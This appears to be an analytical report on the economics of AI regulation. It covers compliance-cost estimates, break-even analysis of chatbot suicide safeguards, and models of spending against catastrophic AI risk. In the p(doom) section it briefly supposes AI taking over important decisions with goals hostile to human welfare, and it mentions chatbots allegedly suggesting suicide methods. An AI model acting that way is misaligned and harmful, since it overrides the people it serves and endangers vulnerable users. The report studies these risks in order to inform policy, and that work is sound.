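The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the European Commission's savings estimate overly simplistic and one-sided. The Commission acknowledged that a delay could postpone some of the AI Act's benefits, but it did not estimate their monetary value. At American values per statistical life and recent exchange rates, the estimated savings of €204 million equal roughly 15 statistical lives. If the delayed duties would have prevented more harm than that each year, the delay costs more than it saves. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

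### California's hours and wages

California's privacy agency has made rules that require many businesses to audit their cybersecurity, assess the risks of using personal data, and let people opt out of some automated decisions. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, explains that the state's economists estimated the cost by multiplying hours by wages. A risk assessment would take 120 hours at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. The rules on automated decisions would take programmers 240 to 360 hours at $91.14 an hour, or about $22,000 to $33,000.

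The California Department of Finance (2024) reported a first-year cost of $3.5 billion for the original proposal. Most of that had little to do with AI, though critics of AI regulation sometimes cite such totals. According to CalChamber (2024), which represents businesses and thought the estimate too low, cybersecurity audits made up $2.1 billion, automated decisions $0.8 billion and risk assessments $0.2 billion. The agency later narrowed the rules, which cut the ten-year cost from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025).

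The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates benefits of $282 billion, almost 60 times that cost. The benefit the agency quantified is a reduction in cybercrime, so the estimate is not evidence that the AI rules are good value. It grows from $1 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037, or about 69% a year, so the total depends mostly on a forecast of crime a decade ahead. The agency also lists an alternative that would cost $7.8 billion, more than the rules it adopted, even though the alternative appears less strict. This may be because the figures come from different rounds of estimates.

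### What frontier developers would pay

Rinehart suspected that officials underestimate the time paperwork takes, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers. Claude and Grok estimated that a Californian risk assessment would take 400 to 580 hours, while ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 hours included the official estimate of 120. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used the same method for the RAISE Act. The models estimated that each developer would spend 1,070 to 2,810 hours on compliance in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year.

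These are weak estimates. A language model can produce a plausible number of hours without any record of how long the work takes, and Rinehart doesn't treat the answers as definitive. The estimates are also based on the June 2025 version of the bill, which still required regular outside audits. The only official American figure he gives for frontier reporting comes from a proposal under President Biden, in which the Commerce Department expected quarterly reports to take a total of 5,000 hours a year, divided among at most 15 companies. Trade groups called that estimate far too low.

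Even the highest estimate for New York, 2,810 hours, is small for the companies concerned. It comes to about $283,000 at $100.61 an hour, the wage California's economists used for lawyers. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists a $500 million annual revenue threshold for large developers in both California and New York, so the cost is less than 0.06% of such a developer's revenue. Adding up separate estimates for California, New York and Illinois would overstate the cost, because a developer can reuse most of the work.

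However, if a law leads a company to run more tests, improve its security or release a model three months later, those changes could cost far more than the paperwork. If the company would have made them anyway, the law adds almost nothing to its costs or to safety. An estimate that excludes the cost of existing precautions, as CEPS's did, must also exclude their benefits.

### Why harms are harder to count

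The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index. But if AI use doubled over that period, recorded incidents per use fell by 22%. Some of the increase may also come from journalists' growing interest in the subject. And the total doesn't measure the severity of harm, because the database can count an embarrassing fake video and a fatal crash as one incident each.

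Many people harmed by AI never report the harm because they don't know it happened. *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?* (Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera, 2025) found that no US state required insurers to tell customers when AI had helped set a price or review a claim. No law required insurers to test whether the systems' decisions were accurate, either. A customer who is wrongly rejected may therefore blame a clerk or not suspect a mistake at all.

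Lawsuits give more detail about fewer cases. In November 2025 lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on one day, four of them over suicides. No court has tested the allegations, and lawyers choose cases with vivid evidence. A family that never sees the victim's conversations has no reason to sue. So the number of suits could be higher or lower than the number of deaths that chatbots cause.

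Companies have access to much more data. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With over 800 million weekly users, that meant about 1.2 million people in a week. This estimate measures how many users are in distress but provides very little evidence of why. In federal surveys, about 5% of American adults report seriously considering suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users at risk.

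The same problem arises with deaths. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a chatbot has 50 million American users with the average risk, about 7,000 of them will die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Some will have talked to it about their despair the night before they died. Lonely and distressed people may also be more likely to use a companion chatbot, in which case its users would have a higher suicide rate than other people even if it did them some good. *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a short Lawfare article by the law professor Margot Kaminski, lists such causation problems among the reasons AI harms are difficult for litigants.

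The transcript of a conversation can be strong evidence, especially if the chatbot suggested a method or discouraged someone from seeking help, but it doesn't show how many other users the chatbot talked out of suicide. An experiment could measure the overall effect by giving a safeguard to 10 million randomly chosen users and withholding it from another 10 million. Apart from the ethical objections, it would probably fail to detect the effect. About 1,400 people in each group would die by suicide, and a safeguard that prevented 1% of those deaths would save 14 people, while chance alone would often produce a difference of 50 deaths between the groups.

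Researchers can measure a chatbot's answers more easily than the effect of those answers on suicides. OpenAI reported that in difficult conversations about suicide, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Nobody has shown how many deaths this reduction prevents.

### How effective does a rule have to be?

A regulator who can't estimate how many deaths a rule prevents can turn the question round and ask how effective the rule would have to be to justify its cost. This is a break-even analysis. The rule's yearly benefit is the value of a statistical life (VSL), times the deaths expected without the rule, times the share of them it prevents. Setting that equal to the yearly cost gives:

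required effectiveness = annual cost ÷ (VSL × expected annual deaths without the rule)

This illustrative example assumes that a suicide safeguard for the chatbot with 50 million users costs $20 million a year, and that the chatbot would cause 20 deaths a year without it. At the HHS value of $14.1 million per death, the loss is $282 million, so the safeguard breaks even if it prevents about 7% of the deaths. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

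| Assumption | Required effectiveness |
|---|---|
| $20 million, 20 deaths, VSL of $14.1 million | 7% |
| VSL of $6.6 million (bottom of the HHS range) | 15% |
| VSL of $21.5 million (top of the HHS range) | 5% |
| Cost of $10 million | 4% |
| Cost of $40 million | 14% |
| 200 deaths | 0.7% |
| 2 deaths | 71% |
| 1 death | 142%, so the safeguard can't break even |

Doubling the cost has the same effect as halving the number of deaths. The number of deaths matters most in practice because it is by far the least certain. A company can find out what its own safeguard costs, and the top of the HHS range is only about three times the bottom, but either 2 or 200 deaths would be hard to detect among 7,000 suicides.

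However many deaths there are, the safeguard needs to prevent only 1.4 a year to break even, since $20 million divided by $14.1 million is 1.4. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the chatbot caused those people's despair, because a referral to a crisis line might save someone whose trouble began long before he opened the app. If it can help any of the 7,000, it needs to save only one in 5,000 of them. A regulator can therefore justify a cheap referral duty without proving that chatbots cause suicides. That proof matters more for a duty to redesign the product, which helps only if the design was doing harm.

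Suppose a frontier-model rule is meant to prevent a single event that would kill 1,000 people. If 15 companies each spend 2,810 hours on it at the lawyers' wage, the rule costs $4.2 million a year. In the last column, the rule also makes them spend much more on testing and security, for a total of $100 million. The probabilities and the $100 million are illustrative.

| Annual probability without the rule | Expected deaths a year | Required effectiveness at $4.2 million | Required effectiveness at $100 million |
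|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 0.3% | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 3% | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 30% | Can't break even |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | Can't break even | Can't break even |

The result here depends on the probability of the event, which experience barely helps us estimate. Three years without such an event would be consistent, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with any annual probability up to 63%, including one in a million. People who disagree about the rule may therefore disagree almost entirely about this probability, and better estimates of compliance costs won't resolve that disagreement.

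Effectiveness is also uncertain. A company that files a report and changes nothing else has not reduced the risk, so a cheap rule can fail even in the top row. However, the calculation counts only deaths. If the event also did $10 billion of damage, the total loss would rise from $14.1 billion to $24.1 billion, and the cheaper rule would need to be only 17% effective at a probability of 1 in 1,000.

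### What the calculation leaves out

Dollar estimates already exist for some harms other than death. Babwah Brennen and colleagues cite a Biden administration estimate that landlords' use of pricing algorithms cost renters an average of $70 a month, or about $3.8 billion in 2023. That equals the value of about 270 statistical lives. A cost-benefit analysis would count much less, because most of the money tenants lose goes to landlords, though tenants might reasonably see that transfer as the harm.

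A safeguard can also take away something useful. Suppose the chatbot ends every conversation that mentions suicide, and one person a year dies who would have lived if it had kept talking. With the original $20 million and 20 deaths, the safeguard would then have to prevent 2.4 deaths to break even, which raises the required effectiveness from 7% to 12%. This calculation still leaves out the loss to people who found the conversations comforting but whose lives didn't depend on them.

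An easily missed benefit of disclosure rules is that they can help regulators find safeguards that don't work. Suppose incident reports give regulators a one in ten chance each year of discovering that a safeguard costing $20 million a year does nothing. Dropping it saves $20 million a year, so each year's reports are worth at least $2 million on average, even if no report directly prevents a death. It would be odd to reject a disclosure rule for lack of evidence about harms, since its purpose is to collect that evidence.

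Discrimination and invasions of privacy are the hardest harms to include. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), argues that risk regulation works best on harms people can measure and may obscure the others. An injury to dignity is harder to count than a crash or a wrong dose of medicine. As an example from an older field, she cites the US nuclear regulator, which refused to consider terrorist attacks because it couldn't quantify the risk.

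Kaminski also objects that numbers can hide political choices. Some lawyers think that avoiding discrimination means treating everyone the same, while others think it means correcting for existing disadvantages. An engineer who chooses a measure of fairness takes a side in this dispute, even if the choice looks technical. Risk regulators also usually assume that people will use a technology and that regulators should fix it, so they may never ask whether it should be used at all.

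Defenders of measurement can easily answer the last point, because a ban can have its own row in the table, as EPA's asbestos bans did. Their main reply is that regulators make trade-offs whether or not they measure anything. Suppose California's rules on automated decisions cost an employer $27,000 and save five applicants from unfair rejection. The rules then cost $5,400 per applicant. When the state adopts or drops them, it is deciding whether fair treatment is worth that much, even if no official calculates the figure.

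That reply is right about the trade-off, but it doesn't fully answer Kaminski's objection. Two applicants might count as wrongly rejected under one definition of unfairness and ten under another, so the cost could be $13,500 or $2,700 each. We can't choose between the definitions by arithmetic, but calculating the cost under each shows how much depends on the choice. The worst mistake would be to leave the harm blank and let readers take the blank for a zero, as happened with the oil-spill rule in Hahn's spreadsheet. Existing AI laws are unlikely to rely too heavily on such calculations, since Kaminski herself observes that they mostly require companies to follow a process and rarely specify how much harm is too much.

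## Would equal weighing of lives raise spending on catastrophic AI risk?

Several economists and philosophers have combined an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is with the kind of value of a statistical life that governments use for road safety and clean air. They conclude that a government that weighed all deaths equally would spend far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. Their case is fairly strong for a budget of billions of dollars a year, but much weaker for the hundreds of billions that some of them recommend.

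### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, consider a set of measures that the US government could take against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They base its likelihood mostly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three catastrophes is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%. The risk of at least one is therefore 17% over the century and about 1.85% in each decade. An average American's risk of dying this way in the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

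They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in a catastrophe. The rest is arithmetic:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
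| American lives saved, on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes in ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

The programme passes the cost-benefit test, at a cost of about $4.3 million per life saved if the lives are also discounted. Most of the assumptions are cautious. The $7 million value per life is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and 7% was the highest discount rate in official use. With the department's main figure for that year, a 3% discount rate and the 0.5-percentage-point risk reduction that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

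No study supports the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. The programme would still break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points is harder to accept because it is more than a quarter of the total risk they estimate for the decade.

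AI is also a small part of the programme. Of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion would go on biological threats, which they can justify without forecasting anything unprecedented. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the biological measures would cost each year. No past AI disaster could support a similar calculation. But Shulman and Thornley allow only up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and at their cautious values this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000.

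### Why they count only people alive today

Many people who worry about these risks are longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's long-term future. They often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives, a far greater loss than the deaths themselves. Shulman and Thornley think governments can't use this argument because many voters don't believe it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed.

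The argument also leads to unacceptable conclusions. If extinction is that bad, a government should demand huge sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies. A government that tried this would lose most of its support.

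Shulman and Thornley rest the case on the interests of people who already exist. If a catastrophe in 2035 were avoided, about 80% of the years of life saved among Americans would go to people alive in 2025. Their share of the benefit is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost, so even a selfish American should want the programme. Shulman and Thornley add that it would reduce extinction risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would, and that voters who cared about the distant future could still choose to fund things like refuges.

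### A share of GDP

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers only the risk that AI kills everyone. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, people could spread the payments over that time, at 5% to 10% of income a year. He compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

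Jones models how much safety spending would reduce the risk, since it couldn't eliminate all of it. His baseline assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Half of that risk can't be reduced, and spending the equivalent of one year's GDP on safety halves whatever remains of the other half. A representative person weighs lost consumption against a better chance of survival, giving no weight to future generations. The best choice in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

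Since all these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2%. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. Zero is the answer when the risk is very small or money does little about it. More exactly, spending is worthwhile in the model only if this product is greater than 1:

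effectiveness of a year's GDP × years of spending × value of removing the removable risk

In the baseline, the product is roughly 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, where 0.6 means 60% of a year's GDP. If spending were a fifth as effective, or the initial risk were 0.1%, the product would fall below 1 and the best budget would be zero.

The middle term looks like a mistake. Ten years of spending buy ten times as much safety as one year, but they also cost ten times as much, so the number of years should cancel out. By Jones's own figures, a year's GDP removes half of a risk that people would pay 60% of a year's GDP to remove entirely. That is a return of 30 cents on the dollar. The problem shows up in his other cases too, when one multiplies the fall in risk by $10 million and compares it with ten years of payments from a GDP of $85,000 per person:

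| Assumption | Jones's best spending, per year | Fall in risk | Value of that fall, per person | Cost over ten years, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 1% risk, a year's GDP removes half of the removable part | 15.8% of GDP | 0.33 points | $33,000 | $134,000 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0.11 points | $11,000 | $71,000 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0.80 points | $80,000 | $197,000 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.07 points | $7,000 | $61,000 |
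| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.43 points | $43,000 | $106,000 |

If we count all ten years of costs and keep the rest of Jones's baseline, spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the best budget is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so someone who trusts those researchers can still reach his conclusion. But he also told Gilson (2026) that even a 1% probability justifies economically large action, which is true only if spending reduces the risk considerably more effectively than his baseline assumes.

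### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones takes it for granted that someone will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask whether anyone should. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it. They split it into the chance that AI able to do all human work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and that goals which were good at first go wrong later and nobody can correct them (p₄):

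p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each of the four is a coin flip, p(doom) is about 19%.

In the main scenario, AI raises economic growth from 1.75% a year to 30%. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept this only if the one-off risk of extinction were below 0.28%. (One passage misprints the figure as 0.0028%.) The limit is so low because the model caps how good life can get, so even vast wealth adds little for people who are already comfortable, far less than they would lose through extinction.

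That ceiling depends on one number, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner set it at 1.5, within the range of estimates from people's economic behaviour. Lowering it to 1 removes the ceiling and raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to 45%. Nobody has estimated the number from choices about extinction, and they acknowledge that applying it there is untested. The model is poor evidence for any particular limit, though it is good evidence that the answer depends on how much people value getting richer.

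Even without the ceiling, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This would put people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been, because the payments begin when AI takes over and consumption then grows at 30% a year. The calculation assumes that the payments remove the risk completely, so it gives an upper limit on what safety is worth and does not show whether spending could achieve it.

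### Current spending

Growiec and Prettner call today's underinvestment in AI safety "colossal", but their main spending figure is an estimate of about $50 million for 2020. Donors gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.8 billion in 2026, based on the sum of entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, compiled in summer 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. Many of the entries are best guesses, and the totals may count some money twice because some funders give to others.

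The list leaves out spending by companies and governments, for which nobody seems to have published a reliable total. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026). This figure excludes salaries, and other companies may differ. For scale, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

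Donors alone are therefore already spending more than the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI. Further spending could still be worthwhile, because they never claimed that $1 billion was the most worth spending. On their cautious values, a government programme of $10 billion a year for a decade would have to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 6,500 to break even. Spending 1% of US GDP, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion a year, over the same period would have to lower it by about 0.5 percentage points, or nearly half of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies for a decade. At the $14.1 million that HHS uses for a life, each budget would break even with half that reduction. The $10 billion programme looks like a reasonable bet to anyone who takes the risk seriously, but spending 1% of GDP would require great confidence that the money would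 work.

### Can policy rest on these probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think that governments shouldn't base policy on anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction by AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and scientists can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small impacts and some physics. Extinction by AI has no similar past events and no dependable theory, so estimates of its probability rest only on personal judgement.

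Those judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Someone who predicts elections very well could therefore overestimate the risk of extinction a thousandfold without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates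 of this risk are biased upward, since people who think AI is terrifyingly powerful are more likely to work on it.

They worry that once billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% probability seems to justify drastic steps such as halting AI development. A democratic government owes an explanation to anyone whose freedom it restricts, and a guess is a weak explanation. They would adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

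Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities lets people see who predicts AI progress well, and that forecasts complement other tools such as scenario planning. She is right about progress, but this doesn't solve the problem of the forecaster who never gives a probability below 1%. A reader of the original essay made the stronger point that if nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI would probably increase it.

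How much the disagreement matters depends on the size of the budget. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade. At the HHS value, the expected loss of American lives is $2.3 trillion a decade, so a programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth about $23 billion before discounting. With the experts' 3%, it would be worth about $180 billion. But if the true risk by 2100 were one in a million, removing all of it would be worth less than $5 billion. A government that spends nothing is also acting on a guess, and its guess is much closer to one in a million than to either group's median. The disagreement is a stronger objection to a ban on training large models, which could cost far more than $23 billion and would burden people who had no part in the forecast.

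### From small risks to extinction

The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks, so it may not extend to large ones. Somebody who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would, at the same rate, have to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. Most people don't have that much, so past a certain point willingness to pay must grow more slowly than the risk.

This is a fair criticism of the $100,000 Jones starts with, although his model partly allows for it by making each further sacrifice hurt more. It is a weak criticism of Shulman and Thornley, because their programme lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 18,000 a year and costs about $1,200 per person over the decade, which is well within the range of ordinary safety decisions.

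Extinction may also be worse than the sum of the deaths. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept more risk to their own lives than humanity should accept to its survival, because when one person dies, others can still have children. If so, the usual value of a life is too low for assessing extinction risk, even without counting future generations.

Governments also have more than one value of life they could apply consistently. American health researchers often judge treatments against a threshold of $50,000 per year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 a year their minimum reduction in risk would be worth $412 billion, barely more than its cost. At $50,000 it would be worth about $206 billion, and the programme as a whole would cost more than it was worth. They reject the lower threshold because it has no particular justification and hasn't kept up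 with inflation or incomes, and they believe that many of the individual measures would still be worth their cost. Still, a finance minister who applied the standard used for medicine instead of the one used for roads could reach a different answer from the same facts.

### Does money buy safety?

Shulman and Thornley's minimum estimate implies that each $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 400,000. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion lowers it by about 1 in 9 million, a reduction about 22 times smaller. The estimates are for different programmes, Shulman and Thornley's mostly for pandemic defences and Jones's for AI safety, and neither is based on measurements.

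Some evidence suggests that money can buy research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment in which nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They closed 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. Such research may soon be cheap, but nobody knows how much closing that gap lowers the chance of a disaster. If the useful experiments cost thousands of dollars instead of millions, the right budget might even be smaller.

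Research also has to change what companies do. Jones describes the competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each may reason that it should race because the others will anyway and it is safer than they are. More grants wouldn't remove that incentive. He suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. An agreement might reduce the risk far more than the research would and cost governments little, so spending is a poor measure of how seriously a country takes the problem.

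### The cost of delay

Slowing AI down would also have drawbacks. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of cures for diseases. Jones found in an earlier paper that if AI also lowers death rates, people might reasonably accept quite large risks of extinction to get the technology.

Equal weighing of lives requires a regulator to count those patients. About 3 million Americans die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 5% of those deaths, and that a safety rule delays it by a year. Then 150,000 people would die because of the delay. The rule would still save more lives than that, on average, if it lowered the chance of everyone in the country dying by more than 1 in 2,200. A regulator who counted years of life would accept a smaller reduction, because the patients would mostly be old and extinction would kill children too. AI might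 also prevent pandemics and wars, or help people start them, and Growiec and Prettner think it is unclear which effect would be larger.

A one-year delay is therefore easy to justify for someone who expects it to cut the risk by a full percentage point, but hard for someone who expects nobody to learn how to make the system safer in that time. The objection applies much less to spending. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme does not require anyone to stop or slow AI research, so it would not make patients wait longer for cures unless it took money or scientists that would otherwise have gone into medicine.

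## Where does ordinary cost-benefit analysis fail for catastrophes?

Shulman and Thornley evaluated their $400 billion programme as an agency would evaluate a new road barrier, by comparing its benefits with its costs and ignoring whatever else the government might do. This method works for a road barrier but can fail for catastrophes, because a country may face several of them, the damage may have no clear upper limit, and many people die at once.

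### Several catastrophes at once

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that each of several catastrophes can be worth averting on its own even when averting all of them is a mistake. In the paper's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen on the same future date, and each will halve consumption. People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption, both now and on that date, to avert one of them. Suppose averting each one costs 35%. Each project then passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own, but carrying out both leaves people worse off than carrying out only one.

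The second project takes its 35% from people who have already given up 35%, so each dollar now matters more to them. They would sacrifice at most 60% to avert both catastrophes, rather than 80%. Paying 35% twice costs them about 58%, so averting both is slightly better than averting neither, but averting only one is better still. The second catastrophe also has an opposite effect, because it raises the amount people would pay to avert the first. If only one threatened, they would pay just 33% to avert it. The second danger makes them poorer in future, so whatever they can save from the first is more valuable.

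The general rule uses three numbers. For each catastrophe i, wᵢ is the largest share of consumption that society would give up, now and forever, to avert it, and τᵢ is the share it would actually have to give up. The third number, η, is the one Growiec and Prettner set at 1.5, for how quickly extra consumption loses its value. For values of η above 1, Martin and Pindyck convert the shares into benefits and costs in terms of welfare:

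Bᵢ = (1 − wᵢ)^(1−η) − 1

Kᵢ = (1 − τᵢ)^(1−η) − 1

The government should then choose the set of catastrophes that makes V as large as possible:

V = (1 + the sum of the Bᵢ in the set) ÷ (the product of the (1 + Kᵢ) in the set)

Doing nothing gives a V of 1. Benefits add but costs multiply, so each further project needs a larger benefit to justify its cost. In one of the paper's examples, η is 2 and there are three catastrophes, X, Y and Z. Averting X is worth half of consumption and would cost a third, so its benefit B is 1 and its cost K is 0.5. Averting either Y or Z is worth three-eighths of consumption and would cost a fifth, so for each of them B is 0.6 and K is 0.25.

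| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | V |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 |
| Y only | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 | 1.28 |
| X only | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ 2.34 | 1.37 |
| X and Y | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 | 1.39 |
| Y and Z | 2.2 ÷ 1.5625 | 1.41 |

A government that dealt with the worst danger first would avert X, then Y, and stop when it found that averting Z as well made things worse. It would never reach the best choice, which does not include averting X. In general, finding the best choice requires comparing every possible set of catastrophes to avert, and with seven catastrophes there are 128 sets.

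Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven real dangers, using figures they call rough. If η is 2, the government should avert a deadly pandemic, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. If η is 4 and the dangers are unchanged, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism or storms. The answer changes because a higher η gives more weight to outcomes that would leave people very poor, and the climate catastrophe is rarer but more severe than bioterrorism or storms.

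AI is not on their list. By their figures, a government that had averted the five dangers chosen at an η of 2 should add a small AI programme only if it was worth at least 1.45 times its cost, valued as if the other dangers were still there. At an η of 4, it would have to be worth about 4.8 times its cost. This higher threshold applies only if the government averts the other dangers. Dealing with the pandemic and the two kinds of terrorism alone would take about 8% of consumption, far more than any government spends on them. A $10 billion AI programme is about 0.03% of American GDP, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis is accurate enough for now. It would not be accurate enough for Jones's proposal to spend 8% or more of GDP on AI safety, because that spending would compete with everything else on the list.

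One measure can also reduce several dangers. Faster vaccine production would help against both a natural pandemic and a germ designed with an AI model's help. Martin and Pindyck's method can treat protection against both as a single project with a single cost. An agency that assessed AI misuse separately from pandemics might reject the project both times, because each assessment would weigh only part of the benefit against the full cost.

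### When the expected loss has no limit

Martin and Pindyck's formulas work only if very severe outcomes are rare enough. If they aren't, the expected loss from a risk can grow without limit. The economist Martin Weitzman proved this result, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe could cut consumption to a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of its present level, and so on without end. If η is 2, we can measure the welfare loss as 1 divided by the remaining share of consumption, minus 1. Each further tenfold fall is a hundred times less likely than the one before in the thin-tailed case, but only ten times less likely in the fat-tailed case.

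| Consumption falls to | Welfare loss | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: expected loss | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.099 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0999 |

The thin-tailed losses add up to about 0.1 no matter how many rows the table has, but each new row adds roughly another 0.1 to the fat-tailed losses, so their total grows without limit. A cost-benefit analysis would then justify paying almost any amount to reduce the risk slightly.

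Weitzman argues that ignorance alone can produce a fat tail. Suppose future consumption follows a bell curve, which has thin tails, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. Economists can estimate the width from past data, but they cannot use a finite record to rule out a much wider curve. When they average over all the widths that fit the data, the resulting distribution has a fat tail. Weitzman's theorem concerns how much people would give up today for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption. He kept that amount finite by limiting how bad things could get, basing the limit on something like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilisation, and showed that the amount rises towards infinity as this limit is loosened.

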